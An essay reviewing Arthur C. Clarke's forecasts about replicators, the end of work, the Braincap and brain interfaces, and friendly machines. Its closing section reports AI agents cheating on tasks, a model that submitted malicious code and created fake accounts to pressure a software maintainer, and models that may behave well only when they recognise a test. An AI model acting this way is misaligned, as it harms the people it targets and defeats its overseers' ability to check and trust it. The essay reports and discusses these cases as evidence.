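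The 1962 chart was right to the year if a driverless taxi counts as an intelligent robot, but that is a generous reading, since the car can do only one job and the chart's entry is a word or two long. Clarke's better forecast of these cars is in the transport chapter of *Profiles*, where he declines to give a date. He expects a car to take its owner to the office when told the destination, drive itself out of town to park and come back in the evening. He also thinks driving by hand on a public road might become a serious offence. He got the service roughly right, but he imagined expensive automatic highways with electronic road signs and navigational grids. Waymo instead put the sensors and the intelligence in the car and left the roads as they were.

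### How the replicator would work

The Universal Replicator also comes from *Profiles*. It has a store of raw materials, a memory and an organiser. The memory holds instructions for making each object, with a catalogue of code numbers for the common ones. The organiser applies the instructions to the materials and delivers the object, or signals that an ingredient has run out. Clarke compares the machine to a tape recorder, which can play any piece of music. A steak would take a few seconds longer than a paper clip but would be made the same way.

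In *Profiles* the replicator might even change one element into another, and so run on only air and water. Clarke warns that without careful balancing it would release more energy than a hydrogen bomb. He exaggerates only slightly, since fusing one kilogram of hydrogen into helium turns about 0.7% of the mass into energy, or 6.4 × 10^14 joules, equivalent to roughly 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The timeline's replicator is less extreme. It uses nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, to turn dirt into diamonds or gourmet meals.

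The economic argument depends on replicators copying themselves. The prototype might cost trillions, but it would first make more replicators, so the second would cost nothing. Every family could then make what it needed at home, and nobody would need factories or farms. Only the recipes would be worth buying. In Kurzweil's notes on the Worcester talk, information is accordingly the only thing of value in 2040.

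Clarke welcomed all this. Chase quotes him calling work "that recent invention of human history". In 1969 he told the writer Gene Youngblood that the goal of the future was full unemployment. He expected an explosion in education and the arts, but he also predicted that by 2050 millions of people would be so bored that they would have their bodies frozen in the hope of a more exciting century.

In *Profiles*, Clarke is much more cautious about the date. He places the replicator after "some centuries of intensive development" and calls the delay fortunate, because our culture would collapse into hedonism if it had the machine now. He reissued those words in the same year he published the forecast for 2040. He probably just hadn't revised the old text, but it is hard to believe he had worked out the new date with much care.

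### Could anyone build one by 2040?

The forecast isn't due for more than thirteen years, but it depends on complete control of matter at the atomic level, which Clarke expected by 2015 and which still hasn't been achieved. Physicists have been able to move single atoms since 1989, when researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Laboratories now make experimental quantum devices by placing individual phosphorus atoms in silicon.

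Building objects atom by atom is hard because they contain so many atoms. A one-gram steel paper clip contains about 10^22, so making one in an hour means placing 3 × 10^18 atoms every second. If a microscopic assembler could place a million atoms a second, the job would need three trillion assemblers. Nobody could build that many one at a time, but if each could copy itself, a single assembler could produce enough in 42 rounds of doubling.

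Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of such assemblers in the 1980s, and Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued publicly about whether they are possible. Smalley objected that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control a chemical reaction, that there was no room for them all, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and pointed to ribosomes, the parts of living cells that assemble proteins from coded instructions. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and can't make steel or silicon chips.

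Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build complicated things and help to copy themselves, but they aren't evidence that one machine could build any object. No one has made a general-purpose assembler, so there is no trend in output to extrapolate to 2040. AI might speed up the chemistry a great deal, but that hope isn't evidence that replicators are feasible.

### Could work end without it?

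Even a perfect replicator would leave plenty of jobs for people who sell their skills and services, because it would only make objects. Someone would still have to push a wheelchair, for example. About half the world's workers are in services, as are about four in five in the United States. In *Profiles*, Clarke writes that once objects are worthless, nothing will be as priceless as "craftsmanship, personal skills, professional services".

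AI is a more plausible cause, since it can do service work directly, but the effects economists had measured by late 2025 were small and disputed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25, and found that their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed ones. Yale's Budget Lab looked at the whole American labour market that autumn and found no clear disruption. Both findings could be right, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

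Neither result is much evidence about 2040. The agents of 2026 are far more capable than the systems those workers competed with, and a fall in junior hiring could be the start of a general collapse or an ordinary reshuffling of jobs.

Automating physical work would also take a great many robots. If humanoid production doubled every year from 13,000 in 2025, manufacturers would have made about 850 million by the end of 2040, for a world that now has more than three billion workers. Robots can work nights and needn't look like people, so they might do more of the work than those numbers suggest, but doubling production fifteen years in a row would be hard for any industry. An end to most office work by 2040 seems possible, but an end to all work seems unlikely unless AI gets very good at building robots.

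In Clarke's future, a family that owns a replicator doesn't need wages because it can make its own food. Today, companies own the AI models and most of the robots, so people who lost their jobs to them would still need an income. If AI and robots did end work by 2040, Clarke would have been right about the event and the date but wrong about the reason. Whether anyone enjoyed the leisure would depend on politics and economics, and he wrote in *Profiles* that these had no general laws a forecaster could use.

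## The Braincap of 2025 and the merging of humans and machines

Clarke put the Braincap in 2025, five years after human-level AI and fifteen before the Universal Replicator. In the *Reader's Digest* wording on Flashbak, neurologists understand all the senses and learn to send sensations straight into the brain, "bypassing ears, eyes, skin, etc." The Braincap they build is a close-fitting metal helmet that gives its wearer any experience, real or imaginary. Doctors use it to feel their patients' symptoms at reduced strength, and it transforms the law by making deliberate lying impossible. Hayadan adds that wearers can connect to other people's minds.

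### The helmet in the novel

Clarke had already described the device in his 1997 novel *3001: The Final Odyssey*. Its hero is Frank Poole, the astronaut HAL killed in *2001*, whom doctors revive a thousand years later. They remove his hair, take a plaster mould of his head and fit him with a snug metal cap. Tiny wires push through his scalp, and the machine takes over his senses to calibrate itself. He sees a grid of lines and then sheets of colour, hears notes from the lowest to the highest, and smells and tastes things that aren't there. In a five-minute demonstration he walks through a redwood forest, breathes under a river and looks straight at the sun.

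Clarke had the idea before he forecast the Braincap. In *The Hammer of God* (1993), a new religion uses a similar device, called Brainman, to spread its teachings. In a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* that Arsov excerpts, Clarke suggested wiring a living brain, already removed from its body, to distant sense organs so that it could take part in "any conceivable experience, real or imaginary".

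The 2025 date was new. In *3001*, almost everyone has worn a Braincap for "more than half a millennium", which suggests that it became universal by about 2500. Clarke's notes to the novel contain a possible source for the new date. In July 1996 he read in a newspaper that Chris Winter of British Telecom thought a device for recording a whole person could be developed within 30 years, or by 2026. In a 1956 novel, Clarke had set something similar a billion years in the future, and he called this "a serious failure of imagination". If he took the date from Winter, he took it from an estimate about storage, which turned out to be easier than the rest. Winter thought recording a person would take about 10 terabytes, which is less than a single hard disk can now hold.

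The novel also mentions that such machines "brain-burned" millions of people, who dropped out of life. Clarke left these people out of the timeline, as his policy of optimism would suggest.

### Reading a brain and writing to one

A brain-computer interface can read signals from the brain, send signals into it, or both. Reading is easier. When someone tries to say a word, neurons in the part of the brain that controls movement fire electrical pulses, each lasting about a thousandth of a second. An electrode very close to a neuron can detect these pulses. A computer counts the pulses at each electrode many times a second and passes the counts to a decoder, a program trained on examples of the person trying to say known sentences. The decoder guesses which speech sounds the person was attempting, and a language model turns the guesses into a likely sentence.

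The decoder can work without anyone understanding the brain's code. It only needs patterns that go reliably with certain sounds, and it can get quite a few sounds wrong because the language model will correct them. The electrodes can also stay outside brain tissue. Physics World's *Plug me in* describes a device from the company Synchron that sits inside a blood vessel in the brain, on the kind of mesh tube surgeons use to hold arteries open. Paralysed people have used it to operate computers.

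To write a signal, the device passes a small current through an electrode, which makes the neurons around its tip fire. In the visual part of the brain, this makes a person see a spot of light, and in the part that handles touch, it makes them feel tingling or pressure on the skin. A detailed picture would require firing the right neurons in the right order, but one electrode sets off hundreds or thousands of nearby neurons at once, whatever each normally does. The brain can learn to interpret crude signals to some extent, but it can't recover detail the device didn't send.

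The skull makes it harder both to read signals from the brain and to write them to it. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the blurred sum of the activity of millions of neurons, from which software can still extract some information. For writing, researchers often use a magnetic coil that stimulates a patch of brain about a centimetre across or more. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 16 billion neurons spread over roughly 2,000 square centimetres, or about eight million per square centimetre, so a coil can't stimulate them individually.

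*Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which a person in India sent the words "hola" and "ciao" to people in France. The sender imagined moving either hands or feet to signal a one or a zero, and a coil made the receivers see a flash for a one and nothing for a zero. The team sent 140 bits in about 70 minutes, or about two bits a minute. A human eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second. At the experiment's rate, one second of sight from one eye would take about nine and a half years to transmit.

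Later work has linked more people, but their messages are not much more detailed. *Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces* (Hildt, 2019) describes a network that allowed a kind of telepathy limited to yes-or-no messages. Two people watched a game like Tetris and told a third, through magnetic pulses, whether to rotate a block. Five groups of three tried it and got about 81% of the decisions right.

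### Five claims due in 2025

The timeline's 2025 entry makes five claims that can be checked separately.

| Claim | True by the end of 2025? | Closest real thing |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists understand all the senses | No | Good maps of hearing and touch |
| Direct input bypasses eyes, ears and skin | Partly | Cochlear implants |
| A helmet does this | No | An experimental ultrasound helmet |
| Doctors feel patients' symptoms | No | Brain scans that detect pain |
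| Deliberate lying is impossible | No | Laboratory tests that people can beat |

Of Clarke's Braincap forecasts, direct input to the nervous system has the strongest case for having come true. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical pulses and send them to the auditory nerve, bypassing the damaged cells of the inner ear. An implant has at most about two dozen electrodes to replace some 3,500 of these cells, yet many users can hold a telephone conversation. But the forecast predicted little that was new, because American regulators had already approved a cochlear implant in 1984.

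Artificial sight is more recent and much cruder. In a European trial published in 2025, surgeons put a two-millimetre chip called PRIMA under the retinas of 38 people who had lost their central vision. Of the 32 tested a year later, 26 could read meaningfully more letters on an eye chart with the device. PRIMA relies on the eye's surviving nerve cells. Researchers in Spain bypassed the eye completely by putting 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind woman for six months. In 2021 they reported that she could recognise some letters and simple shapes made of spots of light.

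Brain implants can also provide a limited sense of touch. At the University of Pittsburgh, a paralysed man controlled a robot arm through one set of implanted electrodes and felt its grip through another. When the sense of touch was switched on, his typical time for picking up and moving an object fell from about 21 seconds to 10.

In all these cases, engineers built something useful without completely understanding the sense. Clarke wrongly expected that understanding to come first and make the devices possible, and scientists still don't have it. GESDA's *Cognitive Enhancement*, a survey of where the science is heading, describes researchers as "far from fully" decrypting the brain and predicts no major breakthroughs there for 12 to 15 years. Smell is especially poorly understood. People have about 400 kinds of odour receptor, and researchers first worked out the structure of one bound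 to an odour molecule in 2023.

### What he didn't forecast

Clarke's 2025 entry is almost entirely about sending signals into the brain, but the most impressive interfaces of the 2020s carry signals out of it. At the University of California, Davis, surgeons implanted 256 electrodes in a man who had nearly lost his speech to motor neurone disease. By 2024 he could hold conversations at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 150 for ordinary speech, and the computer got 97.5% of the words right. In San Francisco, a woman who had lost her speech to a stroke reached 78 words a minute through electrodes on the surface of her brain, although about a quarter of the words were wrong. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) notes that her system could also speak in something like her old voice and move the face of an avatar.

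Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 people in its trials by January 2026. They can use the implant to type, browse the web and play games. The company calls its product Telepathy, but as *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* points out, the implant infers commands such as "move the cursor" and doesn't exchange thoughts. Most of the public information about the implant comes from the company.

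Rao (2018), in *Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain*, proposed combining reading brain signals and writing to the brain in one device that could respond to what the brain was doing. This would be closer to the Braincap. The Pittsburgh arm already does this in a simple form, using electrodes inside the skull.

### Why the helmet matters

Clarke needed a helmet because he expected everyone to use the thing. Few healthy people will have brain surgery for entertainment. The Week's *Neuralink and beyond* (2026) tells of one who had it for science, the neuroscientist Phil Kennedy, who went to Belize in 2014, aged 66, to have his own electrodes put in his brain. He woke up temporarily unable to speak properly, and surgeons removed most of the hardware within months because the wound wouldn't heal. (The wires in *3001* go through the scalp, so even Clarke's helmet is arguably a very tidy form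 of surgery.)

The closest thing to a Braincap is probably an ultrasound helmet from University College London and Oxford. Its 256 sources focus on a spot a few millimetres wide deep inside the brain. In 2025 the team reported aiming it at a relay station for vision in seven volunteers while they looked at a flashing pattern. Scans showed that activity in the visual cortex changed. Unlike Clarke's wearers, who see a mermaid, the volunteers noticed no difference in what they saw.

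Reading brain signals through the skull has gone better. In 2025 Meta reported using brain signals from 35 volunteers to decode what they typed. It got about a third of the characters wrong with a room-sized magnetic scanner, and about two-thirds with electrodes on the scalp. Policy Horizons Canada (2025) thinks that products which turn thought into text without surgery could be on sale within ten years. Those products would still only carry signals out of the brain. *Why brain implants are more than a sci-fi fantasy* (Swetlitz, Rai and Tong, 2026) describes, among other future uses for implants, asking an AI chatbot questions by thought and hearing the answers through headphones.

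### Symptoms and lies

For a doctor to feel a patient's pain, one device would have to detect the pain in the patient's brain and another would have to reproduce it in the doctor's. Detection is partly possible. In 2013 American researchers found a pattern in brain scans that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth more than 90% of the time. Producing pain on purpose is much harder. When surgeons in Lyon stimulated the brains of 164 people with epilepsy at more than 4,000 points, only 1.4% of the stimulations caused pain. Nobody has combined the two steps. Brain interfaces may still help doctors treat patients. In February 2026 CorTec announced, in a release on glia.ca's *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, that a second stroke patient had received its implant, which stimulates the cortex to help the arm recover.

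Lie detection looks easier because it only requires reading the brain, but Clarke claimed that deliberate lying would become impossible, and one reliable way to cheat would refute that. In a 2011 experiment, a brain scanner identified every liar until the researchers taught people to make tiny, invisible movements of their fingers and toes, which cut its accuracy to 33%. In 2012, an American appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to admit a brain-scan lie test in a fraud case.

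Language decoders run into the same problem. A team in Texas had three people listen to stories in a scanner for 16 hours each, and could then reconstruct the gist of new stories they heard. Volunteers defeated the decoder by silently counting or naming animals. A decoder trained on one person also did badly on another, so police couldn't use it on a suspect without first training it on that person.

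Implants make concealment harder. At Stanford, researchers decoded sentences that four people with paralysis only imagined saying, getting up to 74% of the words right, and sometimes picked up numbers that the participants were counting in their heads. To protect privacy, the researchers added a password that the user has to think before decoding starts. But knowing what words someone is thinking doesn't establish whether they are true, because a liar can silently rehearse a false story and a person can sincerely remember something that never happened.

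### Dropping the organic part

Clarke saw the Braincap as a small step in a longer process, which he described in "The Obsolescence of Man", the chapter of *Profiles* that contains his case for sending machines into space. Early tools favoured ape-men with clever hands and upright posture, and so helped them evolve into humans, who were better toolmakers and replaced them. He argued that the successor to humans is the tool itself rather than a better toolmaker.

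Before that, Clarke expected people and machines to join. He credited the idea to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who suggested in 1929 that mechanical parts might replace the whole body except the brain. Clarke imagined people joining temporarily with machines to "become a spaceship or a submarine or a TV network". Swetlitz and colleagues describe soldiers who might one day pilot drones by thought, which would be a modest version of this.

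Clarke then argued that the partnership between humans and machines couldn't last. He considered flesh a poor engineering material. The eye, he said, is worse than a disposable camera, no animal can sense radio waves, and the body spends most of its energy on rebuilding itself. Electronic parts, by contrast, were already a million times faster than neurons. He expected that sooner or later the organic part would become a hindrance and be discarded, and that we would have "nothing to regret, and certainly nothing to fear". He gave no date for this, so it can't be scored as the Braincap forecast can.

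There is some evidence that people can hinder machines. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to make the results worse. People did add something when they were better than the AI, and on tasks that involved creating content. But AI is improving fast, so people are the better partner less often.

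But slowing down a task isn't a reason to get rid of someone, since the task is usually done for people. Clarke also treated two different endings as one. In the passages of *2001* quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Inching Closer to Clarke's Prediction*, the aliens move first their brains and then their thoughts into machines, and live on as spaceships. If that is possible, they may have little to regret, though this depends on whether a copied mind is the same person, as Clarke assumed. In the other ending, the machines continue and humans die out. Clarke defended this by saying that no individual lives for ever, so we shouldn't expect our species to. That is a reason to expect an end, but not to be indifferent to when it comes or who causes it, just as we object to murder even though everyone dies.

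### Would the machines be friendly?

Clarke thought nobody needed to fear intelligent machines because they would be friendly. "The higher the intelligence, the greater the degree of cooperativeness", he wrote. He believed that people who expected a war with machines were projecting onto them aggressive instincts that humans had "inherited from the jungle" and machines had not.

The argument rules out only aggression as a motive for harm. A machine without aggression can still hurt people who are in the way of what it is trying to do. Clarke recognized this in his fiction. In *3001*, the official explanation for HAL's murders is a programming error in his instructions, which gave him control of parts of the mission that the crew didn't know about. Today's models also learn from text written by people, so they still pick up some human aggression.

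*Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, offers some support for Clarke. It measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. These three companies have the strongest public models. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash, an earlier Google model, in 62.8%.

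The difference between the two Google models suggests that company culture isn't the only cause. But developers also train newer models specifically not to cheat, so the results can't separate the effect of intelligence from that of training. If training explains most of the difference, then companies have to work to make models cooperative, whereas Clarke expected cooperativeness to develop without that effort.

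The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) is harder to reconcile with his view. During a test in July, with internet access enabled and safeguards against hacking disabled, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. Asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

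A less capable model couldn't have done this, and ignorance doesn't explain it, because the model could recognise the harm and went ahead anyway. This refutes Clarke's sentence as a strict law, but not as a loose tendency. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which fits the tendency, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved well because of the test. Neither set of tests can establish how machines far more intelligent than people would behave if nobody could check on them.

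Clarke's own chapter contains a better reason for worry than malice. He quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that people might understand and criticise a machine's actions only long after it had acted. Clarke concluded that even machines less intelligent than us might escape our control through speed alone. He seems not to have noticed how strongly this conflicts with the view that we have nothing to fear.

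Clarke was more worried about people than about machines. In a 2002 interview with The Japan Times, he gave humanity "only a 51 percent chance of surviving this century", because he saw few signs of improvement and technology seemed to increase the impact of violence. The interviewer had asked about humanity's destructive instincts, so his answer doesn't prove that he had considered the danger from machines and dismissed it. Friendly machines would not remove the danger he described, since a perfectly cooperative machine would also help violent people.
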